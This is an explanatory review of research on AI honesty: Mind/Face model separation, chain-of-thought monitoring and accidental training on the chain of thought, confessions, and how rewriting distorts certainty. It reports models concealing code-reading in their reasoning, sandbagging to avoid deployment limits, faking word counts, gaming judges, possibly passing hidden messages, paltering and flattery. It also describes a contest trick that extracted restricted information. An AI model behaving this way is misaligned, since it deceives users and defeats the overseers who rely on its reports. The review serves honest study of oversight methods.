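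The results with the judged penalty are better evidence of concealment. Even without any penalty, the judge found mentions of reading the code in only about 17% of chains of thought. The penalty cut that to 6%, and the two remedies together raised it to 21%. In a similar earlier experiment, the model at first noted openly in its reasoning that the code gave the answer as 7. Later in training, it worked through the puzzle again as if it had never seen the code. It sometimes stated in its answer that it could not read the code, even though it had done so in the same turn.

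The polynomial result is not evidence of concealment. A reader pointed out that the unwanted behaviour was writing the expanded derivative, so if the derivative is missing from the reasoning, the behaviour hasn't happened. Drori and colleagues agreed, and now describe this task as showing that a penalty on the answer can greatly change the reasoning. They also regret that the word "obfuscate" in their title may confuse people. The result still matters to a developer who assumed that the penalty would not affect the reasoning.

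The remedies did worst on the questions with hints. The penalised model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often. Each remedy alone restored some of the mentions and reduced the reward. Together they restored nearly all the mentions, but the reward fell almost to zero. Since the reward includes the penalty, this could mean that the model stopped answering correctly or that it kept mentioning the hint in its answers. Either way, the model trained with both remedies did not learn the behaviour the reward was meant to produce.

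All these models are small. A larger model may distinguish more clearly between its reasoning and its answer, which could reduce spillover. The models were also hiding things they did not need to write down. Drori and colleagues note that their results are consistent with earlier work in which models did not hide reasoning when they had to write it out to solve the task. They still advise developers not to assume that reasoning stays candid just because only the answer is scored.

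### The cost of a second model

Running two models takes more computing power than running one. Both have to be in memory, and the Face must process the whole conversation and the Mind's reasoning before it can write anything. Drori and colleagues put the upper limit at twice the computation of a single model, since a developer could always run both models at every step and use whichever output was needed. In one of their experiments, training two models of equal size took 30% longer than training one, without any attempt to optimise the process. A smaller Face should reduce the overhead, because putting finished reasoning into words is easier than producing it.

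The extra cost may be smaller still for companies that already hide the raw chain of thought and show users a summary. If another model writes that summary, the company is already paying for a second model to read the reasoning. One supporter of the design suggested adding a third model to summarise the reasoning for users and remove dangerous details.

### Keeping the reasoning away from the judge

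Neither remedy helps if a mistake lets the software that computes the reward read the reasoning. Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to this software in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The same fault affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and nobody noticed it for a long time. An earlier, separate fault had exposed far fewer episodes for Opus 4.6.

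Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that checking 100 random inputs to the reward would probably have found the larger fault. That fault affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of that size would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries. The earlier fault affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. A better test would be to change only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

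Even so, an appendix to Redwood's article suggests that these accidents are not the main reason Anthropic's models seem to reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do. Its author suspects ordinary spillover from training on answers, because the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and answers and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. If this guess is right, the small experiments by Drori and colleagues show an effect that also occurs in commercial models.

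*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists further threats to readable reasoning, including models that reason without writing words, and adds one of its own, a reward that fails to measure what the developer wants. Separate models would not remove this problem, because if the task score rewards cheating, the Mind will learn from that score even with both remedies.

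### Whether the pair could learn to deceive together

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, sees some value in leaving the reasoning untrained. He compares the reasoning to the diary of a child who has no reason to think a parent reads it. The child may write honestly there, and so reveal deceptions the parent would otherwise have missed. Even if this works only some of the time, he thinks it is better than having no lie detector.

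Demski objects to using the pair as a safety method in deployed systems. The Face learns to write whatever scores well, including flattering or evasive replies. The Mind never learns to hide its reasoning, but it may learn to reason in ways that help a deceptive Face, for example by planning openly how to make a weak result sound strong. OpenAI's report on its o1 model had already described some plans to deceive in the model's reasoning. Demski concludes that the two together would be a capable deceiver, and that relying on them would be as dangerous as relying on a single deceptive model.

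He also doubts that a developer could solve this by discarding the Face afterwards and training the Mind to behave well. The Mind would have practised reasoning about deception, and further training might remove only part of this reasoning and teach the model not to write down the rest.

Demski had compared the proposal to killing the canary before taking it into the coal mine. A defender of the design replied that training would apply only to the Face, and since the Mind is a separate model, its reasoning would still give a warning. Demski accepted that he had overlooked this distinction. The defender also argued that the Face could be a fairly weak model, perhaps no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. Such a Face would need the Mind's help to carry out a clever deception, and that help would have to appear in text that the developer can read.

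Demski answered that he was worried about what happens as models get stronger and what developers would do with the warning. They would have promised not to train on the reasoning, so if it revealed deception, they could only discard the model or make excuses for it. He suggested that they might instead train a new model on examples in which the whole system had been honest.

Reward targeting, which came later, weakens part of his objection by removing the Mind's reward for helping the Face pass a check on its wording. But the Mind still learns from the task score, so it could learn to deceive whoever decides that score.

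Another worry is that the Mind could pass information to the Face in a form that people can't detect. A choice of words might influence the Face even though it means nothing special to a human reader. One proposal adds a model that paraphrases the reasoning before the Face reads it, so that only the ordinary meaning gets through. Demski points out that the success of this approach depends on how thoroughly the paraphraser changes the wording, and on whether the hidden patterns can influence the paraphraser as well. The paraphrasing could also introduce distortions of its own.

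### Confessions

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) tests a method that doesn't require candid reasoning. The model produces a second output, called a confession, that reports how well its answer followed its instructions. Judges can still score the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness and safety, but the confession is scored only for honesty. If the model admits that it cheated, it earns reward for the admission and keeps any reward it earned by cheating.

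Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this separation to an anonymous tip line on which a culprit can report himself, collect the reward and keep the loot. This removes the usual motive for covering up, though the arrangement sounds perverse.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt in the usual way.
2. The software then sends a system message, an instruction from the developer and not the user, asking for a confession.
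3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed. It states whether the answer followed each one, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate judge model scores the report on whether the list is complete, whether the assessment is accurate, and whether it covers the uncertainties.
5. Training applies this score only to the text of the confession.

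Developers can add confessions to any training task because the judge does not need to know in advance whether the answer broke an instruction. According to the Center for AI Safety's ML Safety Newsletter, OpenAI added them in 25% of training cases.

In one example, a user asked for a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that exact counts would be hard, then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession, the model marked the description of the sport as a success and the word counts as a failure.

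The user sees only the letter with its false counts. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." To protect the user, someone would have to act on the report, for example by withholding the answer or attaching a warning.

### How often the model fails to confess

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating, inventing facts and ignoring instructions. Averaged over these tests, the probability that the model broke an instruction and did not confess was 4.4%.

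As OpenAI defines it, the 4.4% figure counts cases in which the model both broke its instructions and failed to report it, so it depends on how often the model broke them as well as how often it failed to report doing so. If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, it failed to report about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in only a tenth of cases, it failed to report 44%.

OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about the model's intentions, but a reader who relies on a false statement is still misled. A confession that repeats the answer's mistake does little to help someone judge whether the answer is sound.

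A confession can also miss a problem that none of the listed instructions cover. In the invented drug trial, a model that writes "the drug halves the risk" might report that it gave an accurate figure in plain language, as the user asked. It would report the misleading emphasis only if it had listed something like "give a fair impression of the benefit" as an implicit instruction. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly report what it is asked to and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about. They think a chain of thought is more likely to reveal those.

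Confessions also worked when the model answered without any chain of thought, so they could remain useful if future models stop reasoning in readable text. In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model the confession, the chain of thought, or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some tests the confession helped. Many of these tests concerned whether a hint or a bias had influenced the answer, which the confessions were not designed to report.

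### Why honesty might be the easier option

A model that learns to fool the judge of its answers could presumably learn to fool the judge of its confessions. Barak and colleagues accept that the second judge is fallible, but they argue that confessing honestly is usually the easier way to earn the reward.

One example is a hard programming task where an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more. Suppose that if the model then denies using the trick, the lie has a 50% chance of fooling the judge. If the model confesses instead, it can point to the exact line of code where it cheated, which makes the truth easy to prove. Confessing earns more than lying if the judge accepts the honest confession more than half the time. Checking one admitted fault also takes the judge less work than searching an entire answer for faults.

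OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge, which scored both answers and confessions on tasks that required exact word counts. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it with tricks like the false numbers in the chef's letter. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the failed answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied.

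This is the best evidence for keeping the two rewards apart, because the answers and the confessions moved in opposite directions under the same judge. It would be stronger with a comparison run in which the model learned to cheat but was not trained to confess. Without one, it is hard to know how honestly the model would have reported its cheating anyway.

### What the training changed

GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before it was trained to do so, so Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was much more likely to state that it had failed an instruction because of the misbehaviour, while the untrained version was more often unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well.

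One test, of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), had the opposite result. The model read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it sometimes gave wrong answers to stay below that mark. After training, it appeared less likely to confess fully. Barak and colleagues found that in most of these cases it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it was trying to avoid the threshold, although the motive is what a developer would most want to know.

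An Anthropic researcher who works on similar methods questioned whether the training had made the model more honest. OpenAI had also checked the model's errors from before the training and found no case of deliberate omission. If its earlier confessions weren't deliberately false, the improvement may have come from more thorough reports. The OpenAI researchers accepted this possibility but would not rule out a gain in honesty, citing the word-count experiment. More thorough reports help developers find faults either way. The difference between honesty and thoroughness matters more for the future, because thoroughness would not help with a model that deliberately hid something.

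In related experiments, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found less support for a separate channel. They trained models to report honestly on their own false statements, and the average rate of honest answers across five new settings rose from 27% to 52%. In three of these settings, the researchers had first trained the models to lie. But they got this result by training the assistant's ordinary replies. They also tried to create a block of text reserved for honesty, with its own style, but no attempt did better than making the ordinary assistant more honest and then asking it to use the block. OpenAI's researchers think their own results challenge this finding, and both groups expect that a separate honest channel can be made to work.

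### A model that can predict its judge

Critics of confessions worry most about models that know what a judge will notice. Such a model could confess to a few small faults and omit the serious one. The judge would have to search the whole answer to check a claim like "this minor formatting error is the worst problem," and so would lose the advantage of having only a single admitted fault to check.

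One critic imagined a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement. The judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing the tampering by itself, and a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it as inaccurate. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model does better by keeping quiet. The critic suggested a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the worst fault the model truthfully reports.

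The OpenAI researchers replied that a model would need to predict its judge almost perfectly for this strategy to be safe. They are looking at giving the judge more computing time than the model it is judging, which would make the judge harder to predict. They are also adjusting the reward to heavily penalise omitting any tampering or judgement call. In the critic's example, the penalty for a discovered omission would have to be more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession for honesty to be the better strategy. That seems achievable, but the required ratio grows as the judge becomes less likely to detect an omission, and if the judge had no chance of detecting it, no penalty would be large enough.

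Developers could also plant opportunities to cheat in the training tasks. They would then know what an honest confession should contain, even if the cheating was too subtle for a judge to spot unaided. The critic worries that a capable model might recognise the planted cases and be honest only in those. The OpenAI researchers agree that models may get better at telling whether they are in training. They hope that, with enough practice, accurate confession will become a reflex, even when a model is otherwise inclined not to confess. The experiments on GPT-5 don't test this.

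Using confessions to improve the answers carries a further risk. The ML Safety Newsletter warns that penalising the behaviour a confession reveals would favour models that misbehave and keep quiet, as well as models that behave well. The developer therefore faces the same restriction as with the Mind's reasoning. The record stays trustworthy only while it never counts against the model, which limits how directly anyone can use it to correct the model's behaviour.

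Honest reports can also reveal things that a system should withhold. One participant in a competition to break AI safeguards told models to sort their output into a reply for the user, a list of concerns and a list of restricted information, and claimed that the user would see only the reply. More than 20 models eventually put restricted information on the restricted list. The OpenAI researchers responded that a model should confess only when the system message requests it, and that it should report that it withheld something and why, without repeating the information. A medical system that must not give patients a diagnosis, for example, would record that it withheld one without naming the disease.

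### Putting the honest reporter in separate weights

Confessions are rewarded separately from answers, but the same parameters produce both. Barak and colleagues see this as an advantage because the model writing the report has access to the internal activity that produced the answer, including reasoning it never put into words, whereas a separate model would see only the text.

Shared parameters also reintroduce parametric spillover. Training the model to write honest reports could change its answers, which might be welcome, but training it to write pleasing answers could make its reports less candid.

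*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest "persona" in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that can be switched on or off. The adapter is off while the model writes its answer, so training the persona cannot affect the answer. The persona writes the report with the adapter on, still using the original model's parameters.

The protection works in only one direction. If the developer later trains the main model to be more pleasing, the parameters beneath the adapter will change, and the reporter may change with them. The developer would have to retest the reporter, and perhaps retrain it, after every update to the main model.

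## The case for one model answerable for both content and wording

In all the designs described so far, one step passes something to another, such as a list of facts, a draft, a solution or a chain of thought. Critics of separation think this handover makes the system less honest. They want one model to decide what to tell the reader and how to word it, and they want developers to judge that model by what the reader ends up believing. The model may still reason before it answers. The critics object to a wording stage whose only job is to make settled content read well.

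### Wording that adds a claim

Suppose a content stage outputs two facts: John went to the shop, and John bought an apple. A wording stage joins them as "John went to the shop and bought an apple." Most readers will believe that he bought the apple at the shop. If he bought it from a market stall on the way home, the sentence misleads them even though both facts are correct.

Philosophers call this kind of suggestion an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry defines it as meaning or suggesting one thing by saying something else. H. P. Grice, who introduced the idea, argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them. If someone mentions the shop and the apple together, listeners therefore presume there is a reason.

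Text-generation programs of the 1990s routinely joined sentences, one of the operations that Reiter described as leaving the information content unchanged. But "John went to the shop and bought an apple" suggests that he bought the apple at the shop, which may be false. Splitting the sentence doesn't help much, because "John went to the shop. He bought an apple." suggests the same thing. To avoid a false suggestion, the wording stage needs information about where the apple came from. The content stage would have to pass that on without any information about which sentences would make it matter. Critics conclude that no list of settled facts can be complete in advance.

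People also use implied meaning on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists "misleading without lying" among its uses, and psychologists use the term "paltering" for misleading people with true statements. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deceptive behaviour in language models, gives the example of quoting a real source accurately but out of context.

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether models mislead in this way when the facts are fixed. It used 160 scenarios in which someone has to make a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario came with three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the six facts twice, once neutrally and once on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to sign up. The instructions did not ask for anything misleading.

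When given a goal, the models included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But they tended to put the favourable facts earlier, a shift equivalent to about one of the nine possible pairs in each scenario changing order. They also changed the phrasing, for example by describing a maximum of $8,900 as "just $8,900". On average, this was equivalent to about one fact in five going from neutral to favourable wording. Another language model judged the phrasing, and the researchers checked a sample of its judgements by hand.

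These models were doing the job of a wording stage, so the result is good evidence that holding the facts fixed does not make a text honest. It is weaker evidence for having a single model, because a model that also chose the facts could have pursued the same goal by leaving some of them out.

### What a handover leaves out

A draft about the invented drug trial might read, "The drug probably reduces the risk, and it probably has few side effects." The first "probably" is there because six cases are too few to rule out chance. The evidence on side effects is strong, and the second "probably" is there only because the model's training favours cautious phrasing. An editor who thinks one "probably" is enough can't tell from the draft which one to keep.

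The choice of hedge might help if each phrase stood for a definite level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 question sets. They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by having it answer the question again several times and counting how often the new answers contradicted that sentence. They averaged these estimates for each hedge, such as "I think".

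Within one set of questions, these averages predicted the model's confidence with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Much of the apparent consistency in how models ranked their hedges came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. An editor who reads "I think" can therefore tell that the model had some doubt, but not how much.

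A content stage could instead pass on its confidence as a number. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, they compared the ratings with the probability the model had assigned to its choice. The average correlation was only 0.135, and the researchers describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel". That probability is also an imperfect measure of confidence, but a rating so weakly correlated with it is a poor substitute.

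Readers add another source of error, because how they interpret a hedge can vary by language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected readings of hedged answers in seven languages. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the least certain phrases than most other groups did, while Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. Each language had only seven to ten usable annotators, so the exact differences may not hold up. But a wording stage that translates a hedge word for word could easily change how certain a claim seems.

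A single model also loses information when it turns its internal state into text. The critics argue that a separate wording stage has only that text and can't recover what was lost.

Making hedges uniform for the sake of style would be especially harmful. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer. Its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. They want each hedge to reflect how uncertain the model is about that particular answer. "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one.

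Withholding every doubtful answer means losing many correct ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, based on how well models typically tell their right answers from their wrong ones, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Useful systems will therefore have to give some answers they are unsure of, so how they word their doubt matters.

### Who answers for the finished text

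When two stages produce a text, each can meet its own standard while the text misleads the reader. In the drug trial, the content stage supplies correct counts and a correct relative reduction. The wording stage, instructed to write plainly and keep every number accurate, writes "the drug halves the risk". The content team can show that the figure is right and the style team can show that it followed its instructions, but neither was responsible for considering what a patient would conclude.

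Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models counts deliberately creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing as deception. It allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to frame painful facts compassionately, as long as the result does not mislead. Under this standard, emphasis is part of honesty, so a model can't excuse a misleading answer by pointing out that every sentence was true.

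OpenAI separates the two more clearly. Its Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which behaviour can change with context. Tone and style can change without a request, so a user who writes casually may get a casual reply. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI writes that these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and that an explicit request keeps any change visible.

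Expressions of doubt are hard to classify as either content or wording. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, reviewed in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gave the rule against lying stronger protection than expressing uncertainty, which it treated as a guideline, like tone. OpenAI may have changed this since. If a request for a more upbeat tone can reduce the doubt in an answer, the reader may end up with a different belief even though no fact has changed.

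OpenAI also notes that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product. If a company added a second model to rewrite the first one's answers, it would still have to decide who is responsible for the combined result.

Models do not always meet these standards. In tests across the whole Spec, OpenAI found compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover personality and tone as well as honesty, so they don't measure how often the models mislead anyone.

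### Reasoning and honest choices

One reason to give a single model both jobs is that reasoning before answering seems to make models more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) presented models with dilemmas in which honesty meant giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis. The user can either accept the praise or correct the manager and lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

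The researchers recorded the model's choice both when it had to choose immediately and when it first wrote up to 64 sentences of reasoning. Models favoured honesty about 80% of the time even without reasoning, although less often when honesty meant giving up more. Reasoning made the honest choice more likely in every model family tested, and longer reasoning generally helped more. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate.

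The reasoning text does not fully support the obvious explanation that the arguments in it lead the model to be honest. Yuan and colleagues took reasoning from Google's Gemma 27B, cut it off before it revealed the decision, and had another model predict the choice. The predictions were right for about 97% of the texts that led to an honest recommendation, but only about 53% of those that led to a deceptive one. Many of the texts read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

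Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable inside the model than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, running the model again, or adding random noise to its internal activity changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. On this account, reasoning works partly by shifting the model's internal state until it settles on a more stable answer, which is usually the honest one.

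This gives critics of handovers a new argument. If part of what makes an answer honest never appears in the reasoning text, a separate wording stage that receives only that text may not preserve it. Nobody has tested this directly. The study also measured which action a model recommends, not what the model itself does. It offered a clear choice between honesty and deception, whereas a writer deciding whether to mention the absolute risk has no such labelled options.

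Other evidence suggests reasoning could make subtler dishonesty worse. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that asking models to reason first increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In JANUS, switching on reasoning nearly doubled the average distortion for one DeepSeek model, from 0.064 to 0.114, but slightly reduced it for Qwen3 32B.

### Tests of worded uncertainty

Reasoning does not seem to fix how models word their doubts either. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared how decisive each step of a model's reasoning sounded with three estimates of its internal confidence. They also compared models before and after reasoning training, and found that this training alone did not bring the wording closer to the model's confidence. The three estimates often disagreed. On one set of very hard questions, the estimates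 of QwQ-32B's average confidence were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70. Any claim about how well a model words its doubts therefore depends partly on the measure.

The strongest result so far comes from a two-stage system in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026). They first trained a model to attach a confidence score to each sentence of its answer. The reward was higher when the score matched how consistently the model gave the same answer, and a further adjustment favoured outputs where the model also correctly judged how well its scores matched that consistency. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then received the answer with a choice of hedges suited to each score and rewrote it to sound natural.

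The table shows how closely the final wording matched the model's internal confidence, averaged over ten sets of questions. A score of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| One model with a special prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| One model trained to hedge | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Trained confidence scores, then rewriting | 0.82 | 0.83 |

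GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, both with the special prompt. These models are much larger but were not trained on this task, so the single model trained to hedge is the fairer comparison. But that model and the two-stage system were trained differently, and the two-stage system had an advantage because its reward targeted the quantity being measured. A single model trained with the same reward to write its own hedges might have done as well.

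The rewriting only slightly reduced the match with internal confidence, which had been 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen when the scores were numerical. This weakens the argument from handovers, because the second model did not have to guess which hedges mattered. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes another separate step that rewrites hedges. This step also did better than prompting a single model, but its accuracy depends on the confidence estimate it receives. Both results suggest that a handover can preserve doubt if the content stage passes on a good confidence estimate for each claim, which ordinary drafts do not contain.

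An answer can be false even when its wording matches the model's internal confidence. Llama answered only 41% of these questions correctly after training, and a model that is consistently wrong would state its mistakes confidently.

### The reply: one reward for everything

Supporters of separation can accept that wording carries content and still distrust a single model, because preference training scores facts and phrasing together, so a pleasing falsehood can score higher than the truth. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that rewarding user satisfaction predictably produces this result. Its example is a model that promises delivery in three to five business days without access to shipping records. Raters prefer a complete, polished reply to "I don't know", so the model learns to sound informed. *Machine Bullshit* offers partial empirical support, finding that training on human feedback was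 associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering.

A written standard may not prevent sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with users. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own specification. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted different feedback signals. In a two-stage system, the same mistake in training the wording stage could have made answers more flattering, but a separately trained content stage would have kept its original claims. Supporters of separation can also cite the legibility tax, the accuracy that a model lost when it had to solve problems and explain them in the same text.

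A single model can still be trained with more than one reward. OpenAI notes that personality and the expression of uncertainty often need different training techniques, and its confession experiments used separate rewards for two outputs of the same model. The weakness of this approach is that training one output can also affect the other.

Critics of separation could instead ask judges to read an answer about the drug trial and estimate how many people in a hundred the drug would help and how certain that is. They would reward the model only if the estimate fitted the data. "The drug halves the risk" would then score badly, because a reader can't work out the absolute benefit from it. But the developer has to know the right conclusion to score the judge's estimate, so this works best on questions where the facts are already settled.

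## Does meaning survive rewriting?

Supporters of separation expect a text's content to stay the same when someone asks a model to change only the wording, while critics expect it to shift. Researchers have tested this on essays, scientific papers, hospital notes and other documents.

In a single rewrite, models usually keep the main claims and most of the names and numbers. They more often lose small details, expressions of doubt, and the limits of a claim, such as who took part in a study. Most of this evidence comes from models that developers have since replaced. The main test of current models, from October 2026, showed much less damage when the prompt asked only for polishing.

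### Essays edited for grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays arguing for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five different instructions: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, complete the essay, or expand it.

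To compare the revisions, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short distance in many directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, mostly in the same direction, into a region where no student's essay had been. Completing and expanding the essays moved them furthest, as expected, but the shift was also large when the models were told to fix only the grammar.

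One student concluded that the country was "perhaps" not ready for self-driving cars, because their "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A grammar edit by Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, America is not ready". The edit drops the "perhaps" and reverses the comparison, so the student's reason for rejecting the cars becomes a reason to accept them.

Embeddings are a rough measure of meaning. They respond to vocabulary and tone as well as to claims, so a more formal style can change an essay's embedding a lot, while swapping "drawbacks" and "benefits" may hardly change it. Abdulhai and colleagues report that conclusions changed frequently, but they give examples rather than a count. Their word counts are firmer evidence that the models changed more than the prompt allowed. When instructed to make only necessary corrections, the models still cut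 pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The students' revisions typically changed each type of word by less than 5%.

Some of the expert comments concerned the essay's claims and evidence, so including them in the prompt may have led the models to change the content even when they were instructed to edit for grammar. But the comments can't explain all of the changes, because the models changed the essays' emotional tone even more without them.

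Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a randomised trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness. They barred a control group of 45 from using AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, they classed 28 as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model. GPT-4o classified the essays' positions, and heavy users' essays were 69% more likely than the control group's to be neutral. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the control group did, but were about as satisfied with them. The light users' essays resembled the control group's.

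The trial is weaker evidence about a wording stage. It randomly assigned access to the model, but people chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Heavy users also had the model write much of their text from scratch, so it often had no settled content to preserve.

### Newer models asked only to polish

The models in both experiments were small, and their developers have since replaced them. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on rewriting 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that appeared before ChatGPT. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked each rewrite for added doubts and qualifications that the original paragraph did not support, and for whether it kept, softened or retracted the original claims.

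When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models produced text with more unsupported qualifications than the originals. Six of the models also polished the paragraphs after being given different descriptions of where the text would appear, and they softened 3–11% of the claims. In another test, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly polished their own output. After three rounds, each had retracted no more than 0.2% of the authors' claims.

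The results changed when the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%, while the much older GPT-4o softened 15% and retracted 0.2%. In one paragraph, GPT-6 Astra replaced the authors' explanation of a result with a statement that their comparisons did not establish that explanation. Asking for scientific accuracy without mentioning reviewers had a similar effect.

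Two PhD students compared GPT-6 Astra's rewrites with the full papers and found that most of the model's retractions corrected overstated claims. But most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. In a small study, human readers found such rewrites harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain, while AI reviewers gave them higher scores.

GPT-6 Astra had seen only one paragraph of each paper, so it was correcting claims without the evidence behind them. A wording stage that did this would be changing content with less information than the content stage had. The same models left most claims alone when asked only to polish, so the results support handling content and wording in separate steps.

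However, both main measures detect only claims that became weaker, so neither would have risen if polishing had changed "may" to "does".

### Claims that become more certain

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for both increases and decreases in certainty. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each rewrite or its original expressed more certainty, without being told which was which.

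| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5–64.0% |
| Rewrite the finding as a news report | 44.3–75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3–38.3% |
| Simplify a radiology sentence for a patient | 12.5–26.8% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty of a claim as to lower it. One radiology report listed a lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but a paraphrase by the small model Qwen3 8B attributed the space to the disease. News rewrites often used openings like "Scientists have" and verbs like "discovered", which make a tentative result sound settled.

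The exact percentages are uncertain because people disagree about how confident a sentence sounds. When 129 people compared a sample of the texts, their agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual did, so the overall direction is credible. Adjusting the prompt reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

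People also exaggerate when they rewrite. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 30% of scientific findings were exaggerated in media coverage. A model can exaggerate at far greater scale, and its readers may not know that the text was rewritten.

Even a small change in expressed certainty can affect trust. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people AI answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each person saw six answers with the model's reasoning, which was either correct or flawed. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing confidence, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

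| Final sentence | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 96% | 4.14 |
| None | 91% | 3.97 |
| Doubtful | 84% | 3.75 |

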